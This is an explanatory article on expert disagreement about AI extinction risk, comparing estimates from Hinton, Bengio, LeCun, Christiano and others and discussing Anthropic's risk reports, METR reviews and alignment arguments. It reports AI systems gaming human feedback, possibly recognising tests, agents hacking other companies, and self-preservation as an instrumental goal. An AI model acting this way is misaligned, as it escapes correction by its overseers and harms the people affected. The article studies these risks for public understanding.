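# Expert disagreement about AI extinction risk, and the researchers who left industry to warn about it

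## What the disagreement is about

Researchers who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could wipe out humanity, and the disagreement extends to the small group of people who made the current technology work. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, in which a large network of simple connected units learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of today's leading AI works this way. Hinton and Bengio now think AI may end humanity. LeCun isn't worried about that "at all", according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

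Hinton, LeCun and Bengio know each other's work very well. LeCun held a fellowship in Hinton's laboratory and later worked with Bengio at Bell Labs, when many of their colleagues thought neural networks were a dead end. According to Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*, Hinton helped to develop backpropagation, which traces a network's errors back through its layers so that the network can improve. LeCun developed the type of network that became standard for images, and Bengio found a way to represent words as patterns of activity. Around the time of the award, they also sounded much alike. LeCun thought the smartest AI systems had less common sense than a house cat, Bengio thought human-level AI might take a very long time, and Hinton's stated worry was autonomous weapons.

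By autumn 2026, Bengio was telling the news agency AFP in an interview that humanity is "losing control" of the technology (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). A few weeks later in Seoul, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction (박, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026). Technical skill can't settle the matter, since all three have it. But some of the confusion arises earlier, because people use one word for several quite different events.

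### Four outcomes

Extinction is the death of all humans. Disempowerment means that humanity survives but permanently loses control over its future. People might live in reasonable comfort while AI systems make every decision that matters. A catastrophe kills a great many people but leaves survivors who can rebuild, as Europe did after the Black Death killed a third of its population. Everyday harms, such as a self-driving car crashing or a lending program treating some applicants unfairly, are already happening.

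Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, classify such outcomes by scale and by whether humanity could recover. They call an outcome catastrophic if it affects at least about 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. Those affected need not be killed, so mass unemployment could qualify. They call an outcome existential if humanity could never recover from it, which includes extinction, permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. A researcher who gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe may therefore believe that most of that risk comes from outcomes in which humanity survives.

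The slang term "p(doom)", a researcher's own estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster, is looser still. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some researchers use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that in 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. It is unclear whether he meant that everyone would die.

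### Two routes

People could use AI as a weapon, or AI could slip out of human control without anyone wishing it.

Concern about misuse gained support from an unexpected source in October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet*. Its study of 17 threats to human health, covered in Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) and the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), put only nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI in its top category, threats that could cause extinction before 2100. It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because the commission thinks them extremely improbable over that period. In the AI threat it describes, someone uses a model to design or modify a pathogen or a toxin, and the model supplies know-how that once took years in a laboratory to acquire. The commission also considers both nuclear conflict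 and malicious use of AI unlikely dangers, as Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reported, so its ranking reflects how bad the worst case would be and doesn't mean that the commission expects it.

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it would be impossible or extremely costly. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines it more broadly, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Neither definition requires malicious intent or deaths. A runaway program that engineers shut down after a week could meet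 the panel's definition but not the report's.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It's difficult because developers train the system by rewarding results that look good, rather than writing the goal into it, and then find out what it learned. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. Sometimes the reward only roughly matches the real aim. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers any more correct. In other cases, the system learns the wrong lesson from its examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

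An agent that misses a coin hurts nobody, but the extinction argument is about similar errors in a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. A chess program that beats every human player isn't a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes an example from Hinton in which someone asks an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system concludes that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one works out that its users didn't mean that, because they wanted a better world to live in. This doesn't reassure Hinton much, because he expects a system far smarter than humans to take control from them much of the time anyway, simply to get the job done.

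The remaining term is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. It matters because it could speed up AI development. If one generation took a year to develop and each generation halved the time needed for the next, the entire infinite series would take only two years (12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months), leaving people little time to notice a fault in one generation before the next arrived. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the pace may never pick up.

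Axios quoted Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, on what he expects if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment". He expects them to "permanently lose control of it", and says that in that case "most people could die". By the definitions above, he expects disempowerment if alignment doesn't improve and considers mass death possible, but he doesn't mention extinction.

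### What a probability of extinction means

An insurer might put a driver's chance of crashing this year at 5% because about one in twenty similar drivers crashed in past years. There are no past extinctions caused by AI to count, so a probability for that event is subjective. It measures how strongly one person believes that the event will happen, given what that person knows. Someone who puts the probability at 10% thinks extinction is about as likely as drawing a red ball from a bag of ten red balls and ninety white ones.

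Such numbers have some value. Weather forecasters give them every day, and anyone can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster said 70%. But that check needs many forecasts and many outcomes. Human extinction can happen at most once, and if it did, nobody would be left to check the forecast.

Even if humanity survives, that would be only weak evidence about whose estimate was better. If a pessimist gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and an optimist gives it 1%, they give survival 90% and 99%. Surviving the ten years would therefore favour the optimist by a factor of only 99/90, or 1.1. An outsider can still check whether a person's estimates are consistent with each other. Extinction within ten years can't be more likely than extinction within a century, or than "extinction or disempowerment" over the same ten years.

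Hinton has given figures for the risk himself, but he told CNN that people who do so are "just giving you their gut feeling", Axios reports. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected in September 2026 that Hinton's number came from neither science nor research. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). Huang has a point about where the number comes from, but that doesn't show the risk is small, because someone who confidently puts it at 0.01% lacks the same data. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI takes roughly this position. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

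According to Axios, people in AI laboratories can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. The public hears it as passengers would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Unlike an AI laboratory, however, Boeing could base its figure on test flights and crash records.

### Who counts as an expert

News stories use "AI expert" for at least four kinds of people, and they know different things.

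Published AI researchers can be expected to know how AI systems learn and where they fail, but most of them work on narrow technical problems. A career spent improving image recognition gives a person no special insight into what AI will be able to do in thirty years or how governments would react to it.

Safety researchers, whose main work is preventing harm from AI systems, should know the extinction arguments best, along with the experiments on systems that deceive their users or evade oversight. But people often enter this field because they already worry about AI, so a high average estimate of extinction risk among them partly reflects who chose the job.

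Staff at the frontier companies, which train the most capable models, see things that outsiders can't. According to 董's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, Bengio has said that scientists there usually notice risks months before a model reaches the public. Staff may also own shares in the company they discuss, and some have signed contracts that limit what they can say.

Professional forecasters assign probabilities to future events. The best of them, known as superforecasters, have excellent records on questions that are settled within months or a few years. They probably know how often dramatic predictions fail. But many have no technical background in AI, and a good record on next year's elections may not carry over to an event with no precedent.

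Many people belong to more than one group. Hinton was a prominent academic and also worked at Google for over a decade, until 2023. Some of the relevant knowledge lies outside all four groups. For example, whether an engineered virus could kill every human is a question for biologists.

### The statement of May 2023

For years this was mostly an argument among specialists. It became a public question on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In the preamble, the center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make it widely known how many experts shared that concern.

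More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton and Bengio first. It also named the heads of three companies building the technology: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, signed too, as did scientists who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. No leader signed from Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist at the time.

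It is easy to read too much into the statement, because it gives no probability or date and doesn't specify whether the danger comes from misuse or loss of control. Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50%. The list of signatures also isn't a survey, because it leaves out people who disagreed. The statement did show that leaders in the field and the industry were concerned about extinction, but a mass audience noticed this concern only in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning.

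An outsider can assess a claim about AI extinction risk, whether alarming or reassuring, by first identifying which outcome, route to it and time span the speaker means, and asking for the reasons behind the claim. It then helps to compare the view with surveys and forecasting panels, and to consider the speaker's expertise and track record, and what they stood to gain or lose by saying it.

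## What leading researchers say the risk is

Reporters have described Hinton's "10 to 20%" both as the chance of human extinction and as the chance that AI takes control, sometimes within thirty years and sometimes with no date. Comparing it with anyone else's estimate requires knowing which event each speaker meant, by when, under what conditions, and whether the number is the speaker's own view or one adjusted for what other people think.

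Even when researchers give a timeframe for the risk, the dates can be unclear. Some talk about the first ten years after somebody builds powerful AI, and nobody knows when those years will begin.

Conditional estimates can also mislead readers. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, but thinks there is only a 30% chance that anyone will build it this century. The researcher's overall estimate of extinction by that route is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. A newspaper could accurately print either number, and readers would get a very different idea of the researcher's view depending on which one it printed.

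Adjusting to other people's views is often sensible. A doctor who learns that three good colleagues read the same scan differently should become less sure of the diagnosis. But this kind of adjustment makes published estimates harder to use. If ten researchers each move towards the group's average before they speak, their numbers will agree much more closely than their original views did, and anyone who averages those numbers will be counting the same opinions several times.

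### Christiano's several answers

People often asked Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI alignment head, how likely a really bad outcome from AI was. In a 2023 post about his views on doom, he answered several versions of the question, and his estimates differed widely. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

| What happens | By when | Christiano's probability |
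|---|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | No fixed date | 15% |
| Any AI takeover, including by later systems that AI builds | No fixed date | 22% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | Within ten years of powerful AI | 11% |
| Most humans die from any cause | Within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

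Christiano thought almost all of the takeover risk fell within the same ten years, so his 46% includes the 22% for a takeover and another 24% for other disasters. Most people die in about half of the takeovers (11 of the 22 points) and in 9 of the other 24 points. In the remaining 26 points, more than half of the total, the future is damaged beyond repair but most people are still alive, so 46% is far higher than the chance he gave to everyone dying.

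Even Christiano's 20% figure is for the death of "most humans," by which he meant more than half. He gave no separate figure for extinction.

All five of Christiano's figures assume that people will make a realistic effort to prevent the worst. When readers asked about a scenario with no effort to avoid a takeover, he raised his estimate for systems built by humans from 15% to about 50%. If the neglect went on indefinitely, he thought an eventual takeover was perhaps 80 to 90% likely, though he also complained that "no effort" isn't a very clear scenario. Someone could therefore quote him accurately at either 11% or 90%.

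He told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another without having learned anything new. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his day job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that one, let alone the others.

Most of this context is lost when someone copies a number into a list. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. The book's website has a page of expert quotations, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which keeps Christiano's exact wording for the 20% and the 46% but leaves out the warnings about precision.

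### What Hinton has said

Hinton's estimate, often quoted as "10 to 20%", is probably the best known, and it has changed over time. In an early interview, transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, he said only that it was "not inconceivable" for AI to wipe out humanity. Until recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but he now expected it to take 20 years or less. Later in 2023, the year he left Google, he began putting the chance that AI would have catastrophic consequences at about 10%, according to 凤凰网.

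*The Problem*, a 2025 essay by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues including Yudkowsky and Soares, quotes a more specific estimate from Hinton. He said that if he were advising governments, he would tell them there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. This estimate specifies an event and a time frame, but Hinton chose the number for a particular audience.

At a question-and-answer session in April 2024, Hinton said his own estimate of the existential threat was more than 50%. He explained that he doesn't usually give that figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that about 10 to 20% would be plausible after allowing for the opinions of everybody he knows. The well-known range is therefore a compromise between his view and his colleagues' views. The book's website quotes only the "more than 50 percent", while news stories usually give only the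 10 to 20%.

Hinton repeated the range on BBC Radio 4, as ZME Science reported. When a former British finance minister in the studio remarked that his estimate was going up, Hinton agreed that it had, if it had changed at all. In 2025 he told CBS that there was a 10 to 20% chance that "these things will take over", and called it "just a wild guess", according to TechSpot. A takeover is a different event from extinction, but by June 2026, Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, was describing Hinton as believing in a 10 to 20% chance of extinction within 30 years. Lichtenberg doesn't quote Hinton giving that number.

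Hinton gives the same range for an AI takeover and for extinction, probably because he uses one estimate for a general sense of danger and doesn't adjust it to each interviewer's question. Taken literally, the matching ranges would mean that every AI takeover kills everyone, whereas Christiano thought about half of takeovers would kill most people.

Hinton's view of how soon AI could cause a disaster has changed more than his view of how likely it is. On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026, the presenter asked him about Jacob Coxon's claim that there is a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within ten years. Hinton thought 10% wasn't unreasonable and 1% would be silly, though he said nobody really knows how to estimate the risk. According to 凤凰网, he also said he used to think such a disaster was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer.

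The same percentage over a shorter period means a higher annual risk. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over thirty years is about 0.35% a year, while a 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year. If the higher rate continued for thirty years, the total risk would reach 27%. Hinton surely didn't calculate this, and his estimate is a gut feeling, so the exact figures shouldn't be given much weight. But a higher estimate is consistent with his other remarks. In December 2025 he told CNN that he was "probably more worried" than when he left Google, because AI had progressed faster than he expected (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*).

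In October 2026 he again gave a figure of 10 to 20%, this time for extinction in the coming decades. He compared it to a warning that a car has a 10% chance of overturning, saying nobody would get in or need a more exact number to decide. That month he also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). In November, when a journalist asked him whether AI might really exterminate mankind, he said there was "a significant chance of that" but gave no number (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

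### The other estimates

The table below gives the latest traceable statements from other prominent people, with Hinton's two most recent ones for comparison. In the date column, "undated" means that the number comes from a news story that doesn't give the date of the original statement. An "unspecified" event usually means that the source gives the number as p(doom) or the chance of "doom" without defining the term.

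| Who | When | Estimate | Event | Horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | October 2026 | 10 to 20% | Extinction | Coming decades | 凤凰网 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | November 2026 | "Significant chance" | Extinction | None | Kennedy |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
| Yann LeCun | Undated | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Unspecified | None | Axios |
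| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Axios |
| Elon Musk | Undated | About 20% | Unspecified | None | Axios |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | August 2025 | The "expected outcome" | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods | None | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Roman Yampolskiy, safety researcher | Undated | 99.99% | Unspecified | None | Axios |
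| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May 2023 | No number | Signed the statement on extinction risk | None | Center for AI Safety |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction | Next ten years | Axios |
| Jan Leike, Anthropic | 2023 | Between 10 and 90% | Unspecified | None | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | 2023 | Over 80% | Unspecified | None | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
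| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly OpenAI | 2023 | 70% | Unspecified | None | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | 2023 | About 20% | Her own death from AI | Before 2100 | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |

Most of the horizon column is empty because only Hubinger and Krakovna gave a percentage for a period with a definite end. Krakovna's interviewer asked how likely she herself was to die from AI before 2100, and she said 20%. That isn't an estimate of extinction, since she could die in a pandemic that someone designed with AI while most of humanity survived. But the figure appears on a page about catastrophe, so it is easy to mistake for one.

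Legg's answer is fifteen years old but still a useful example, because he named the event and counted time from the arrival of human-level AI, then gave a range so wide that it amounts to not knowing. He said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Leike's "between 10 and 90%" rules out LeCun's view at the low end and Yampolskiy's at the high end, though it also sounds evasive.

LeCun's comparison with nuclear war ranks the two dangers without estimating the probability of either. Someone who thought nuclear war had a 10% chance of destroying civilisation could agree with it and still put the risk from AI at 5%. His other statements are harder to reconcile with an estimate that high. In 2023 he called the alleged threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", TechSpot reported, and in 2026 he still said it didn't worry him at all.

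Amodei's position is unclear. Axios also gives his estimate as 10 to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome", without saying when he gave that range. If the range is older than the 25%, he has settled on its upper end, but he might just as well have been answering a different question. Hinton said in the 2025 CBS interview that he and Musk agreed on a 10 to 20% chance of AI taking over.

Summaries distort Yudkowsky's view most often, partly because of the title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a conditional claim. Bensinger and colleagues make the same claim, and also argue that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. Hinton once told an audience that Yudkowsky was 99.999% sure of doom. The book's website denies this and says that so many nines "would constitute an insane degree of confidence". Yampolskiy's estimate is nearly that high,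 at 99.99%.

The website also objects to quoting a single p(doom). Two people may give the same high number, one because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe and the other because they think it can but won't. They want quite different things from a government. The objection is fair, and it's a good reason to ask what an estimate is conditional on.

### Who has changed position

Among the changes in estimates that have dates, Hendrycks's was the largest increase. In 2023 he said his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier.

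Bengio's change is harder to measure because he put no number on his earlier view that human-level AI might be far off. By 2023 he had spent weeks asking people for reasons not to worry, since he would be much happier if they convinced him. Nobody had, and he put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%. His "losing control" remark of autumn 2026 sounds more alarmed, but it describes where things are heading, so it can't show how far his estimate has moved.

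LeCun's view has hardly changed since at least 2023, and neither has Yudkowsky's opposing view. Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's online name) and Sabien (2026) marked the first anniversary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a review of the year subtitled "One Year Closer".

A change of mind deserves some attention because it suggests that the person learned something new, but it doesn't show that the new view is right. Hinton and Bengio both became worried as AI improved faster than they had expected, while LeCun saw the same improvement and did not become worried.

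### Today's models and tomorrow's

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as low. A few weeks later Hubinger, who leads a research team at the company, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. The two assessments are compatible because the company was rating models that existed in July 2026, while Hubinger was talking about everything anyone might build by 2036.

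He had made this distinction a year earlier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written under his online name, evhub (2025). He called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. He thought it was a close call whether he would rather trust the considered values of one Anthropic model or those of an average human, and would probably have picked the model.

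In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that the risk is "low" because its models probably don't have strong abilities that they hide from testers, and the misalignment it already knows about is unlikely to do great harm. It considers it very unlikely that a model could be severely misaligned in all its behaviour without anyone noticing. If something did go wrong, it argues, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. Dangerous abilities or tendencies might appear suddenly as models get larger, and models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

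METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its success in training the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

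If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, that becomes less reassuring as models improve. Hinton made a similar point on CBS when he compared humanity to the owner of a very cute tiger cub. The cub is harmless now, but that is almost no evidence of how dangerous it will be in a year.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication, although METR says that the company removed nothing and that no conclusion changed. An outside check on these terms is better than none, but it is weaker than an inspection by a regulator who can demand documents.

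The ratings rose during 2026. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but not negligible. By August, Anthropic had raised its own rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", as a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted. Neither rating comes with a percentage, so it's impossible to say how large the increase was.

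METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered AI systems that do AI research, and this time its staff saw much more of Anthropic's private data. They again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. That finding is little evidence of how dangerous the July models were, but it matters because recursive self-improvement would begin with automated research.

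AI systems can behave badly even when the risk of catastrophe is low. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked other companies, and Yudkowsky and colleagues put this episode at the centre of their review of the year. Early in 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* had judged that current systems couldn't cause a loss of control. The July break-ins don't refute that, since humans regained control, but the agents did some of the things that a loss of control would require.

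Nobody has a good way to turn these ratings into a forecast for the next decade. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is, to put it generously, "nascent". There are no settled methods for testing whether increasingly powerful systems would try to undermine human control, and it's hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Measurements of the July models therefore can't support either Hubinger's 10% for the next ten years or a confident claim that those years will be fine.

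### Which disagreements survive

Two estimates conflict only if one person couldn't sensibly believe both. By that test, much of the apparent disagreement in the table goes away. Someone could agree with Hubinger that extinction within ten years has a 10% chance, and with Krakovna that she has a 20% chance of dying from AI before 2100, because her estimate covers a longer period and doesn't require everyone else to die. Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" is compatible with Hinton's 10 to 20% for extinction if Amodei's phrase includes disasters that people survive. Hinton's usual range is lower than his "more than 50%" only because the range allows for his colleagues' opinions.

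The gap between Hinton and Yudkowsky may also be smaller than it looks. Someone who is certain that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, but who thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will stop it in time, would put the overall risk at 20%, which is within Hinton's range. That person would disagree with Hinton about what governments will do at least as much as about AI.

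The gap doesn't close completely, as Christiano's numbers show. In 2023, he estimated about a 50% chance that AI systems that humans build would take over if no one tried to prevent it, and he thought roughly half of takeovers would kill most people. That implies about a 25% chance of mass death, under a condition that is if anything harsher than Yudkowsky's, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die. Christiano's September 2026 warning brought him closer to them on loss of control, but it didn't go as far as extinction.

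The disagreement between LeCun and Hinton doesn't narrow when their views are compared on the same event and date, because there is no probability both would accept. LeCun dismisses both extinction and the broader event of an AI takeover, while Hinton thinks an estimate as low as 1% would be silly.

Yampolskiy's 99.99% is also inconsistent with Hinton's views, including his private estimate of more than 50%. Hinton added at the time that humanity had a good chance of surviving, whereas Yampolskiy's figure leaves one chance in ten thousand. Kokotajlo, at 70%, has said that people who put the risk below about 20% are being very unreasonable, which would include most of Hinton's public range and everything LeCun has said on the subject. Even if all of them were asked the same question, with the event and date specified, their answers would still be very different, because they expect different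 things from the machines and from the people trying to control them.

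## Why researchers with the same evidence disagree

Hinton and LeCun can read the same papers and try the same models, so missing information explains little of their disagreement. They differ over an argument that continued AI progress would lead to everyone's death. Bensinger and colleagues set it out as four claims: AI abilities won't stop at the human level, a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. Hinton and Bengio share the worry but are much less sure of the conclusion.

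Differences over each claim multiply along a chain like this. Someone who gives each claim a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets a 66% chance of catastrophe (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 50% each, the result is about 6%, and at 20% each, below 0.2%. Fairly ordinary disagreements about each step can therefore produce final estimates that differ by a factor of hundreds.

In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, accused people who fear extinction of starting with a couple of assumptions and then adding one dubious assumption after another. He has a point, but anyone can make a likely event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. The chain of assumptions also leaves out people who use AI as a weapon, so disproving one of them wouldn't reduce the total risk to zero.

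### How capable AI can get

Bensinger and colleagues argue that once people find a way to automate a task, computers usually become far better at it than any human. Their best example is the board game Go, where AI went in about a year from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one against the strongest. They would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

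But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play itself millions of times without needing anything from outside the computer. Most of the world isn't like that, which is the stronger part of Pinker's case. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write the forecast "AI 2027", challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), where he called most doom scenarios "preposterous". The first of his four arguments there was that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can't know things about the world that only observation and experiment reveal.

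In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass humans. He also revisited Pinker's doubts from 2022, when GPT-3 couldn't reliably add one trophy to two and Pinker guessed that larger models wouldn't fix such failures. GPT-4 did the sum easily, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

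Alexander also has evidence against the idea that abilities are separate tricks. Across generations of AI models, those that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills. Psychologists see a similar pattern in humans, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and have found versions of it in rats and other animals.

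Alexander has the better argument about whether models will keep improving, and he is right that nobody has a good reason to put the limit just below human level. But Pinker's remark about experiments still holds. An AI can check a proof without interacting with the outside world, but it can't check a plan for outwitting several governments that way. It would have to act on guesses about how people would react, some of which would be wrong. We don't know how much this would slow a superintelligence down, and comparing GPT-3 with GPT-6 doesn't settle it.

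Other sceptics reject the idea of superintelligence. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that it is "a science-fiction term", though he wouldn't go as far as calling it absurd. The computer scientist Cal Newport says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI aren't able to create it. He thinks the abilities of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, are more limited and uneven than company announcements suggest. Their abilities are certainly uneven, but Newport accepts that a system that was hopeless at some tasks and superhuman at hacking could still do a great deal of damage.

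### Goals that nobody asked for

Skeptics often object that a machine has no wish to survive or to rule, while the worried researchers think it could be dangerous without one. An agent told to keep a company's website online can't do the job if somebody switches it off, so staying on is useful to it, as are money, computing power and other people's passwords. Agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same sub-goals, which safety researchers call instrumental convergence.

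This shows that self-preservation would be useful to an agent, but not that a trained system will pursue it. Most people don't steal, even though stealing could help them get more done. So whether a system pursues self-preservation depends largely on its other goals and limits, which LeCun thinks engineers can design.

In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun sketched a system that predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the plan with the lowest "cost". Engineers would fix part of how this is calculated so that learning could not change it. A plan that broke the built-in limits would score badly however well it served the task.

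But such a system can avoid harm only if it can recognise it. It would predict the results of its actions with a model of the world learned from examples, so a permanent rule against hurting people would be only as reliable as the model's predictions of what would hurt them. The frontier companies also aren't building their leading models this way. Even if LeCun is right about his own design, he could be wrong to be relaxed about theirs, although he would answer that theirs can't become superintelligent.

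Some mathematics supports the hope that engineers can design a machine to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues imagined a robot that isn't sure whether people would like what it is about to do. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to them and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an average value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits instead, and a human who knows the answer stops it only when the action is bad, the average rises to 0.6 × 10 = +6. So a robot that aims to do what people want, but is unsure what they want, does best by letting them switch it off.

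That works as long as the human knows better. The robot in this example is 60% confident that the action is good, so if the human makes mistakes, waiting beats acting only when the human is right more than 60% of the time. A robot that was 99% confident would defer only to someone who was right more than 99% of the time. This rule is sensible for a machine that knows less than its owner, but much less comforting for a superintelligence, which might be very confident and wrong. Nobody has shown how to give a language model this attitude reliably.

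Today's chatbots mostly behave helpfully, and the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why that shouldn't give people hope. Soares answered by comparing AI training to human evolution. The general idea is that natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, and their descendants used their intelligence to invent sweeteners with no energy in them. Training may likewise produce a system that behaves well under training conditions but pursues something else when it has more options.

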